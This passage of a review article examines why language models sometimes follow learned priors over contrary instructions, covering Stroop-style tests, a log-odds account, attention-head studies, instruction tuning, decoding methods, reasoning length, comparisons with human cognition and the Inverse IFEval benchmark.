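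| Items | Congruent | Incongruent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 56.7% | 28.5 points |
| Squared | 63.4% | 29.7% | 33.7 points |

The researchers use "computation" to mean the number of parameters, not longer reasoning. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, small models did much worse on incongruent items than on congruent ones, while large models did about equally well on both. On the squared versions, small models scored near chance, and large models did well on congruent items but scored below chance on incongruent ones.

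Wang and colleagues compare this with people who have to answer at a set moment. In the first 200 milliseconds people can only guess, in the next 200 the distractor misleads them, and after that they become increasingly accurate. In this analogy, a larger model would resemble a person with more time. The analogy is loose because the models differ in much more than size, and because even the largest did not overcome the conflict in the squared tasks, whereas people eventually do. An earlier conference abstract, Luo (2025), reported similar behaviour and limited overall competence in 108 models.

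None of these models has a component built for control, unlike the network of Cohen and colleagues, which has task units. If large models can still name the colour of a conflicting word, a dedicated component is not necessary, at least for single items. This is consistent with the results for long lists, since GPT-4o also did well with five words.

Larger models may also do better because they recognise colours and objects more accurately, and without neutral items the study cannot separate this from better control. Comparing answers to two questions about the same pictures gives some indication of whether perception is the problem. On the Stroop pictures, 37 of 43 models were about equally accurate at naming the colour and reading the word. On the labelled photographs, 35 of 47 were better at reading the label than at naming the object, with average scores of 82.0% and 72.1%. Poor perception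 could therefore explain part of the trouble with photographs, but it is a less likely explanation for most models' errors with coloured words.

A few items reverse the usual conflict. One kind shows an animal in the wrong place, such as a giraffe in the ocean, and asks for its natural habitat, so the prior gives the right answer and the picture distracts from it. Such items made up only 3% of the total, but on them a model can resolve the conflict by relying on what it has learned.

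The remaining dispute is over what counts as passing. TechRadar notes that GPT-5 can do the task without errors in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running a program. Patel told Dolan that a model that uses code or written reasoning avoids the test, as a person would by blurring their vision to keep from reading the word.

The comparison is convincing for code, because a program that measures pixel colours never has to process the word. It is less convincing for written reasoning, because the model still has to get each colour from the same picture, and writing the instruction out again is one way of keeping to it. Psychologists also do not always treat such methods as cheating, as with the strategies healthy people use in the Hayling test. The result with reasoning is the relevant one for judging whether a model will follow an instruction, while the result without it is relevant to Patel's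 question of how well the underlying network suppresses a learned response.

Patel also concedes that more training would probably let models handle longer lists, but expects the skill to be specific to the task. This could be tested by training a model on long lists of coloured words and checking whether it also improves on flanker tasks or changed proverbs. If it did, it would have learned something more general than how to name colours.

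## What decides whether the prior or the instruction wins?

Larger models are less likely than smaller ones to follow some instructions that contradict their priors, and more likely to follow others. Simple arithmetic can produce both results, and experiments on models' inner workings give some idea of how realistic that arithmetic is.

### A simple account in log-odds

Without an instruction, the habitual answer is more probable than the instructed one, so the log-probability margin is negative. Call the size of that negative margin the *pull* of the prior. Adding the instruction raises the margin by some amount, the *push* of the instruction:

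margin = push − pull

This is Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues used, written in logarithms. In the earlier proverb example, the pull is ln 10,000, or 9.2, and the push is ln 100, or 4.6. The margin is 4.6 − 9.2 = −4.6, so "fonder" wins.

Both terms can grow with model size, because a larger model usually recalls the proverb more reliably and interprets the request more accurately. The table below is an invented illustration with three models whose pulls are 1, 4 and 6, and only the push differs between rows. The last column gives the chance of the instructed answer, 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), if the model samples one of the two answers in proportion to their probabilities.

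| Trend with size | Push (small, medium, large) | Margin | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 2, 3, 4 | 1, −1, −2 | 73%, 27%, 12% |
| U-shaped | 2, 3, 7 | 1, −1, 1 | 73%, 27%, 73% |
| Improving | 2, 6, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 73%, 88%, 95% |

In the inverse row, the instruction's push doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but the prior's pull grows sixfold, so the largest model follows the instruction far less often. The distractor account also allows scores to fall while understanding improves, but it assumes that the small model guesses. In the push and pull account, the small model can start well above 50%, as the smallest PaLM model did on Redefine and Resisting Correction.

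The equation is true by definition, because the push is whatever the instruction adds. It becomes testable if we assume that the push is the same for weak and strong habits. Each extra unit of pull should then reduce the margin by one unit. Evidence that strong habits are no harder to override than weak ones would contradict this prediction.

### Do the two terms simply add?

The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect the effects of the prior and the instruction to add, at least partly. A transformer gives every possible next token a score, and the difference between two tokens' scores is their log-odds. Each layer adds to a running total, and the model calculates the scores from that total. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models recall facts through several such contributions. When a prompt asks which sport an athlete plays, some attention heads add support for facts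 about the athlete, others add support for sports in general, and the right sport gets support from both.

The data on redefined words fit the simplest version badly. Across all 11 of Wang's models, an extra unit of prior strength came with only 0.086 units more interference. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure: if "hospital" is simply a commoner word than "forest", that counts towards prior strength but cancels out of the interference. However, controlling for word frequency and several other factors raised the figure only to 0.114. A better approximation is therefore

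margin = push − w × pull

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the instruction itself reduces. In Wang's data *w* would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The instruction then works in two ways, by supporting the new answer and by turning down the old one, as the task units do in the network of Cohen and colleagues.

Other results suggest that prior strength sometimes matters very little. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source in the prompt 97% to 100% of the time when they were unsure of the stored fact, and 94% to 99% when they were sure of it. Percentages this close to 100 can hide a real effect, because a fall from 98.5% to 96% is a full unit of log-odds. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the account. It found that rules a model had met often in training were less resistant to contrary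 evidence, whereas earlier work suggested they would be more resistant.

### Facts that compete with the prompt

Researchers have examined the competition most closely with false statements about well-known facts. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" These prompts create a conflict between context and memory rather than give an instruction that contradicts a prior, but they still show what happens when a word in the prompt competes with one the model has stored.

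Yu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models gave the real capital more often when the country's name was common in the training text, and larger models gave it more often overall. Both results would be expected if the prior's influence grew with training frequency and model size.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3 families, and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. Some of this correlation arises because small models have not learned the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the books' authors even when the prompt contained no false statement. For capitals and official languages, which most of the models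 had learned, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.43, compared with about 0.8 for the other kinds of fact.

The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in the two largest Qwen3 models. Wording often mattered more than model size or frequency. Rewording the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could shift a model's share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more. So a model has no fixed tendency towards or away from the memorised answer for a given fact, and results from one wording may not hold for another.

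### Attention heads that favour memory or the prompt

The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each head raises "Warsaw" relative to "London". In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, Yu and colleagues identified one *memory head* that favoured the stored capital and one *in-context head* that favoured the city in the prompt. They multiplied the output of each of these two heads by a chosen number.

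The unaltered model gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 changed these figures to 86.2% and 4%. A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect, so this intervention is stronger than switching the head off. Strengthening the in-context head raised answers from the prompt by only 12 percentage points, and strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only to 50%.

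The memory head mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues tested the same change on facts from other fields, both memorised and in-context answers became rarer. The head therefore seems to supply knowledge of geography rather than a general preference for memory over the prompt.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 model continued with the false answer 96% of the time. Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution toward the true answer. They mainly attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple". Disabling both heads reduced true answers from about 4% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised true answers to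 50%.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removed whole groups of attention heads by setting their output to zero. Across eight models, on questions about capitals, removing heads that worked against the stored answer raised that answer's share from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the prompt's answer raised that answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. The same heads also worked for questions about official languages, countries and continents, so these groups were less specialised than the single head in Pythia.

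Later studies limit what these results can explain. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues but found that GPT-2 was mostly not responding to the word "Redefine". The model gave even fewer true answers when the prompt began with "Fact Check" or "Review". True answers rose from 5% to almost 50% when the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), so the model had largely been copying a repeated sentence rather than following an instruction.

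The original data also made the true answer easy to find, since many product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the company's name. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either a larger model uses more heads for this task, or the method misses the important ones.

Attention heads do not keep fixed roles either. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which memory heads and context heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict, so it is risky to attribute the outcome to any one head.

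### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning should push a model harder towards following the instruction, but it can also make the model more sceptical of its prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after tuning. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model adopted a false claim, such as "Lionel Messi plays basketball".

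| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after | Detailed passage, before | Detailed passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The models were not told to accept these claims, so the drop after tuning does not show that tuned models are worse at following instructions. In the untuned models, suppressing the five most important context heads cut reliance on the prompt by 31 to 83 points, while suppressing five random late-layer heads had almost no effect. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning, which suggests that tuning changed how strongly existing heads contributed.

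Further training can make memorised answers more or less common, depending on the model. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it reduced them by about 13 points on average in Qwen3 but raised them by about 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

Comparing a model only before and after tuning can also miss changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during training. One test was Memo Trap, in which an explicit instruction conflicts with what the model has learned. As Llama2-7B trained on a common set of example requests and responses, the share of phrases it gave the requested ending rose from 40% to 70%, then fell. On questions about a passage of invented world events, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 40% to almost 90%, then also fell. Scores on standard tests kept improving throughout, so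 a developer watching only those scores would have missed the declines.

Goyal and colleagues tried several explanations for the decline:

- Tuning might teach the model more facts that conflict with the test. But removing examples that mentioned countries or their capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals.
- Too few examples might come with a passage to read. But the decline remained when they kept only examples with such context.
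- The context might often be unnecessary. When they removed the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without it, the decline almost disappeared.

An example of unnecessary context is a biography of Messi followed by a question about which country he plays for. The model can answer from the biography or from memory, and training rewards both. Early in tuning, the largest errors come from examples that require the context, so the updates teach the model to use it. Once those errors shrink, examples like the Messi one have more influence, and the model can improve on them by relying on memory. The researchers proved that this reversal can happen in a simplified one-layer transformer, where the first update shifts attention towards the context and the next shifts it back.

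This explanation fits two other studies of tuning data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that context-dependent examples were rare in all three datasets it examined. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained on examples with context rely more on context and less on stored knowledge.

Training on examples that contradict known facts helped only with similar conflicts. When Goyal and colleagues added such examples, the model improved on altered biographies but not on Memo Trap, which tests whether a model can change a proverb on request. The model's accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 76% to 62%. These experiments used models from 2023, and developers have since changed their tuning methods considerably.

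### Strengthening the instruction without retraining

*Context-aware decoding*, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), increases the push while the model writes. The model calculates the probability of each next word twice, with the context and without it. The method then favours words that the context made more probable:

adjusted P(word) ∝ P(word | with context) × [P(word | with context) / P(word | without context)]^α

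The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. An instruction can serve as the context. In this invented example, α is 1:

| Word | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Adjusted value | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fonder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 × (0.60 / 0.90) = 0.40 | 4% |
| heavy | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.01) = 9.00 | 96% |

The instruction alone raises the margin from −4.50 to −0.69, a push of 3.81, but "fonder" is still ahead. The adjustment adds the push again and brings the margin to 3.11. In general:

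adjusted margin = (1 + α) × push − pull

The method therefore works only if the instruction already pushes the model toward the intended answer. If the model misunderstands the instruction, that push may be zero or negative, and multiplying it does not help.

Jin and colleagues compared this method with removing heads and with telling the model to use the context. The table shows the percentage of answers that LLaMA2-7B took from the prompt.

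| Type of fact | No change | Told to use the context | Context-aware decoding | Opposing heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, in one sentence | 53.7 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 97.4 |
| Capital, in a passage | 4.0 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Official language | 80.3 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Country | 46.8 | 41.5 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| Continent | 69.1 | 80.3 | 98.2 | 99.4 |

Instructing the model worked very well for capitals in a single sentence, helped somewhat with continents, and made the rest slightly worse. The other two methods helped in every row. But LLaMA2-7B was not instruction-tuned, so it is a poor guide to how chat models respond to such an instruction. Its result for passages is also unusual, because a coherent passage made all 31 models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study more likely to adopt the false answer.

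Goyal and colleagues report that context-aware decoding yields smaller gains in instruction-tuned models. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) criticises the method for applying the same α whether or not there is a conflict. Researchers were still developing variants in late 2026, including the one in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026). Relying more on the context is not always desirable, since the context may be wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) found that it can also do harm when stored knowledge ought to decide the answer.

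### Does longer reasoning help?

When a model reasons before it answers, repeating the instruction should strengthen the instruction's influence, but writing out the whole proverb may strengthen the prior instead.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. They also reran nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, all from 2025, and asked for different amounts of reasoning. On the tasks with a strong prior, accuracy changed as follows when the models reasoned for longer:

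| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Memo Trap | Fell when reasoning was switched on, then stayed level | Rose | Rose |
| Redefine | Rose | Roughly stable | Roughly stable |

The drop on Memo Trap may not be a real difference between developers. Claude's accuracy fell between the setting with no extended reasoning and the first setting with it. The OpenAI models always reason, so they could not be compared this way. Among the settings with reasoning, no model got worse on any of the three tasks as reasoning increased. On the other six, results were mostly flat or improving, and all three models stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens. The earlier pattern of larger models scoring worse therefore did not reappear with longer reasoning.

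Gema and colleagues presented simple counting questions in the style of well-known paradoxes, and Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. When the researchers added more irrelevant material, o3 became more accurate. They suggest that the extra material disguised the resemblance to the paradoxes, so o3 no longer treated the question as a familiar hard problem.

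*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* also attributes errors on altered puzzles, such as the one about infertile rabbits, to a preference for familiar reasoning. Once a model has written that the infertility must be temporary, every later step builds on a premise that favours the usual answer. Researchers could test this by replacing that sentence with the puzzle's actual condition, that the rabbits are infertile, and letting the model continue. If the explanation is right, the model should then often reach the correct answer.

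More checking can help, but models do not reliably do it when it is needed. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on two styles of reasoning, one that goes straight to an answer and one that rechecks earlier steps. Rechecking helped on arithmetic under changed rules but hurt on factual questions. By default, however, the models reasoned too little on the arithmetic and too much on the factual questions. Forcing the reasoning to start with "Let" or "To" could change its structure, length and accuracy. The amount of reasoning may therefore matter less than whether the model returns to the condition it was given.

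### Time and mental load in people

Extra reasoning usually reduces models' belief bias on syllogisms, as extra time does for people. But in both, the extra effort can also strengthen the influence of the prior. Trippas and colleagues found that belief affected people's accuracy on complex syllogisms only when they had enough time, and reasoning models' extra steps sometimes lead them back to a famous solution.

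In some human studies, a demanding second task increased belief bias on syllogisms. Models have no close equivalent of such a task, and the nearest available test is adding irrelevant text to the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens on plant biology between a false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by as much as 28 points in some Qwen3 models and 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. The added text also moves the false statement further from the question, so it may change how easily a model finds the statement rather than how much capacity it has left to follow it.

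## Does a similar error pattern mean a similar cause?

A child who cannot subtract and an adult who overlooks a minus sign may write down the same wrong number. Similarly, people and models can both make errors when a prior favours the wrong answer, but for different reasons.

### Five levels of likeness

The claim that models make errors "like people" can mean at least five things, and each is harder to establish than the one before.

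| What is alike | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Both do worse on incongruent items than on congruent ones | Found for belief bias and for colour words |
| Size | Both lose about as much accuracy on the same test, under the same conditions | Similar on one set of syllogisms; much larger in models on colour words |
| Hard items | Both fail on the same items more often than chance predicts | A weak correlation on syllogisms |
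| Response to time, practice and instruction | Changing each one affects both in the same way | Mixed |
| Mechanism | Altering parts of each system changes its errors as one shared account predicts | None |

Errors in the same direction are weak evidence of a shared cause, since any system that uses prior expectations will probably make them. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, asked ChatGPT trivia questions that contained an error, such as calling the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, and told it to answer "wrong" if it noticed one. Like people, the early-2023 model reported fewer errors when the wrong word was close to the right one ("cat") than when it was more distant ("mouse"). But it reported only 13% of the close errors and 17% of the distant ones, so the human-like difference was small compared with the share of errors it missed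 in both cases.

The same mechanism can produce effects of different sizes. In the two-pathway model of the Stroop task, more practice at reading increases interference without changing the network's design.

To compare hard items, researchers have to allow for chance. Two unrelated solvers who each get 80% of items right will both succeed on 64% and both fail on 4%, so they match on 68%. A common measure, *Cohen's kappa*, counts only the agreement beyond that:

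kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two solvers match on 84% of items and would match on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa has to be calculated separately for congruent and incongruent items, because otherwise a shared tendency to make more errors on incongruent items would be enough to produce agreement.

Comparing how models and people respond to time and instructions is a stricter test than comparing their errors, because if the errors share a cause, the same changes should reduce them in both. Reasoning before answering reduces belief bias in most models, and more time reduces it in people on some tasks. Elaborate instructions also reduce people's bias, whereas removing the instructions barely changed results for the models Lampinen and colleagues tested. Nobody removed the instructions for people, so these two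 results are only roughly comparable.

### Where does the bias come from?

One explanation is that people and models learn from the same kind of world. Most of what people experience and models read is believable, so a system that lets content influence its conclusions will usually reach better ones, or predict the next word better. This *shared-world* explanation accounts for similar biases in two systems with very different designs, without a special mechanism for each task.

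This explanation works less well outside logic. The word "red" doesn't usually appear in red ink, so it explains little about Stroop interference. It also doesn't predict how large the bias should be, or explain why writing out the reasoning nearly removes the bias in some models.

The *copying* explanation is that models reproduce mistakes people make in writing. The best argument for it is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, including the errors. Lampinen and colleagues add that people, too, may learn some reasoning habits by imitation.

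If models copied people's errors, they should make the same ones, but on the card-selection task they made people's typical mistake, choosing the two cards named in the rule, less often than people did. Copying explains failures on Memo Trap even less well. People nearly always write "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" correctly, so a model that answers "fonder" when told to end the proverb with a different word has learned correct text and used it in the wrong place.

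Researchers could run the training experiment suggested earlier on two sets of artificial text, for which the explanations make opposite predictions:

| Training text | Shared-world prediction | Copying prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly true premises, no reasoning errors | Belief bias | No belief bias |
| True and false premises equally common, human errors included | No belief bias | Belief bias |

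If both sets produced the bias, both explanations would be partly right. The models would have to be good enough at logic for a bias to be visible, which may make the experiment expensive.

### Do models lack a counterpart to inhibition?

A third view is that the likeness is superficial, because people can hold back a habitual response and models have no equivalent ability. Patel and colleagues come close to this view when they claim that transformers lack executive control. The argument is strongest for the Stroop task, where people mostly slow down, while Hou and colleagues found that models often give the wrong word. People also seem to have separate machinery for control, which language models lack. Lampinen and colleagues note that this control is thought to reside mainly in frontal brain regions outside the language areas, and patients with frontal damage do worse on the Hayling test.

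But a system can perform a function without having a separate part for it. Even the smallest GPT-2 model has attention heads that lower the score of a competing word, although in the iPhone example that word came from the prompt, not from memory. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a single network may learn a control mechanism that chooses between conflicting responses based on context.

Many image classifiers answer "elephant" when given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) reports that when researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, the networks began to answer by shape. The earlier error came from what training had rewarded, not from an architecture that was unable to ignore texture.

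A direct test would look for components that lower the habitual answer's score in many different tasks. If disabling them made a model fail on changed proverbs, redefined words and conflicting colour words but didn't affect its performance on neutral items, that would be good evidence of a counterpart to inhibition. If each task depended on different components, that would support the sceptical view. The results so far are mixed. One memory head in Pythia mattered mainly for facts about geography, but the groups of heads that Jin and colleagues removed mattered for four kinds of fact.

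The sceptical view is compatible with either of the other explanations, because they concern where the prior comes from and the sceptical view concerns what happens when an instruction opposes it. A model could acquire its expectations much as people do and still lack people's way of overriding them. On present evidence, the shared-world explanation fits belief bias better than copying does. The claim about inhibition fits large models, and models that reason before answering, less well than it fits small models that answer directly.

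### Comparing people and models fairly

A test can make two systems look different by placing an extra burden on one of them. Developmental psychologists call these burdens *task demands*. For example, a child may know the answer but not understand the question.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same problem in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. They tested each ability with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For grammar, for instance, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave a higher probability. The more demanding methods generally produced lower scores, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested.

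The exception was a set of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, but favoured strange answers much more than either. Comparing only the correct and tempting answers would make the small models look better at avoiding the tempting answers than they were.

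Task demands are harder to reduce when the test measures the ability to override a learned expectation. Hu and Frank include the need to hold back a response among the demands that can hide a child's knowledge, but a Stroop test is meant to measure the ability to do exactly that. Making the task easier by removing the conflict would mean no longer measuring that ability.

Firestone distinguishes *competence*, what a system knows or can do in principle, from *performance*, what it does in a particular test. For example, babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. He recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

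In one example, image classifiers confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to do the same, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance, even though the errors had seemed unlike anything a person would make.

For the Stroop comparison by Hou and colleagues, this advice would mean using the text version that the models received and having people answer in one word, before a deadline, with no chance to correct themselves.

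People and models may also receive different amounts of instruction and practice. In a 2023 paper on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, Lampinen pointed out that people in an earlier study had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When given a short prompt containing examples, large models did better than those people.

Giving people and models the same instructions does not guarantee a fair test either. Lampinen and colleagues caution that examples of wrong answers can help people learn but usually make models worse, presumably because the examples imply that some answers should be wrong. In their card-selection task, people clicked on cards one at a time and could revise their choices, whereas models had to name both cards at once.

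A comparison can also mislead by judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". A model that accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion falls short of perfect logic, but the students in the first 1983 experiment nearly always made the same mistake.

### What could stand in for response time?

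Much of the evidence on people comes from response times, which have no obvious equivalent in models. A model that answers in a single token does about the same amount of computation whether the item is congruent or incongruent. Researchers have tried using the model's confidence and the length of its reasoning as substitutes.

The margins that Lampinen and colleagues measured, described earlier, are one gauge of a model's confidence. On sentence completions, they were linked to people's response times even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and believability, but the link was only just significant for syllogisms and absent on the card-selection task.

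Asking a model how confident it is works less well than measuring the probabilities it assigns to answers. Hou and colleagues compared both measures on general-knowledge questions in 41 models. Given one correct and one wrong answer, models assigned a higher probability to the correct one about 76% of the time, but stated higher confidence in it only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

For reasoning models, the number of tokens they write before answering is a more natural candidate. De Varda and colleagues, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that this number predicts people's response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports their correlations as 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of task, including syllogisms. Reasoning length thus accounts for about 12% to 79% of the variation in average response times.

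A correlation between how long people take on a problem and how much a model writes can come partly from the problem's length, since longer texts take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length and still found a correlation on problems about choosing the best explanation. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on 50 items with invented words, although o4-mini wrote more on some items that took people longer.

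People and models could also spend more effort on the same problems for different reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) set two open OpenAI models to low, medium and high reasoning effort on six tasks. The models' match with human response times stayed almost the same across these settings, which Hu and Wang take as a sign that models acquire the match in training. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* warns that these correlations do not show that people and models use the same procedure.

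None of these studies isolates interference. A closer counterpart to the Stroop test would compare the length of models' reasoning on incongruent and neutral items, using equally long prompts and counting only correct answers. If models wrote more on the incongruent items, the conflict would be lengthening their reasoning, much as it lengthens people's response times.

### Did the model misread the instruction or fail to follow it?

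When a prompt asks for an exact copy of a sentence containing "prios", the user may want the misspelling preserved or may have mistyped "priors" without noticing. A model that corrects the word may be treating it as an unintended typo.

People make similar corrections when they read. *Noisy-channel* theory treats a sentence as a message that errors may have damaged on the way, so that readers weigh what the writer probably meant against how likely each error is:

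P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

This theory uses Bayes' rule, as McCoy and colleagues' account does, but to infer the writer's meaning. In 2013, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested the theory with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the candle received the daughter. Many readers answered that the daughter had received something, as if the writer had left out "to" before "the daughter".

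Suppose a reader thinks the sensible meaning of a sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the literal one, and that writers drop a "to" once in 200 sentences but add a stray one once in 2,000. If the sensible meaning requires a dropped "to", the odds favour it by 1,000 / 200, or 5 to 1. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" makes sense only if the writer added a stray "to", so the odds are 1,000 / 2,000, or 2 to 1 in favour of the literal meaning. Readers do give more nonliteral answers when the sensible meaning requires a dropped "to" than when it requires a stray one.

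Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, repeated the experiment with 40 healthy adults. Those who also read sentences with obvious mistakes, such as "in the time of nick", gave nonliteral answers more often. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed". Adding one letter to "gift" fixes the sentence, but writers get the verb wrong more often than the noun. People's corrections reflected both these error rates and which meaning was more plausible.

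Cai and colleagues gave 20 sentences like the candle-and-daughter one to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. It gave nonliteral answers to 74% of the implausible sentences and 3% of the plausible ones. As with people, the rate was higher when "to" seemed to be missing (92%) than when it seemed to have been added (56%). Vicuna, a smaller open model, showed no reliable difference in either comparison.

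These results make it plausible that some corrections of "prios" are sensible guesses about the user's meaning. This explanation fits Memo Trap less well, because its instruction names "heavy" as the last word, which a user is unlikely to type by accident. The crowd workers who checked the copying task also all kept the errors, so they did not find the same prompts ambiguous.

Clearer wording can help to separate misreading from a failure to override the prior, but better performance alone is not enough to tell them apart, because in the log-odds account a clearer instruction may simply add more weight against the prior. The test needs wording that changes how likely an accidental error is, and a control prompt that adds emphasis without changing that likelihood.

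| Change to the prompt | If the model misread the request | If it failed to override the prior |
|---|---|---|
| State that the odd spelling is deliberate | Corrections almost disappear | Some remain, mostly for the most familiar words |
| Stress that the instruction matters, without mentioning the spelling | Little change | Corrections may become rarer |
| Add obvious typos elsewhere | Corrections become more common | Little change |

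A word's familiarity helps distinguish the two explanations only if the prompt has ruled out a typo. Otherwise, both predict more corrections when the word is familiar, because a familiar word is also more likely to be the one the user intended. Researchers could also ask the model in a separate prompt which spelling the user wants. If it answers "prios" but then writes "priors" when copying, it probably understood the request and failed to carry it out.

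The cause of similar errors in people is also unsettled. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a dispute over whether readers of implausible sentences form the wrong meaning, or form the right one and lose it while answering a question about the sentence.

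## How much does this matter for instruction-following in use?

How much these failures matter in practice depends on how often people give instructions that contradict a model's learned expectations, and on how often models then fail. Researchers have measured the failures in some detail but know much less about how often people give such instructions.

### A test of eight trained habits

*Inverse IFEval*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, has 1,012 questions from 23 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Its eight question types reverse the conventions described earlier, which models learn from example responses.

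Other language models mark the answers. At first their marks matched human experts' marks 88% of the time. The researchers then chose the most accurate model for each type of question and improved the marking prompts, which raised agreement to 98%.

All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 75.7 out of 100 at its high reasoning setting, and GPT-5 scored 73.7. The plain version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answers without reasoning first, scored lowest, with 30.4. The next table compares the two versions of the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B on the English questions.

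| Type | Example of what the model must do | Plain version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Point out that none of the offered answers is right | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| Intentional flaws | Write sentences with a set number of typos | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Code without comments | Write a working command and nothing else | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten tips with no list and no paragraphs | 21.7 | 57.9 |
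| Deliberate errors | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Misleading resemblance | Answer an easy question that looks like a standard maths problem | 46.8 | 40.3 |
| Changed instructions | Follow only the last of several requests | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Counterfactual answers | Answer from a passage that contains a false claim | 51.9 | 68.5 |
| Total | | 40.3 | 54.2 |

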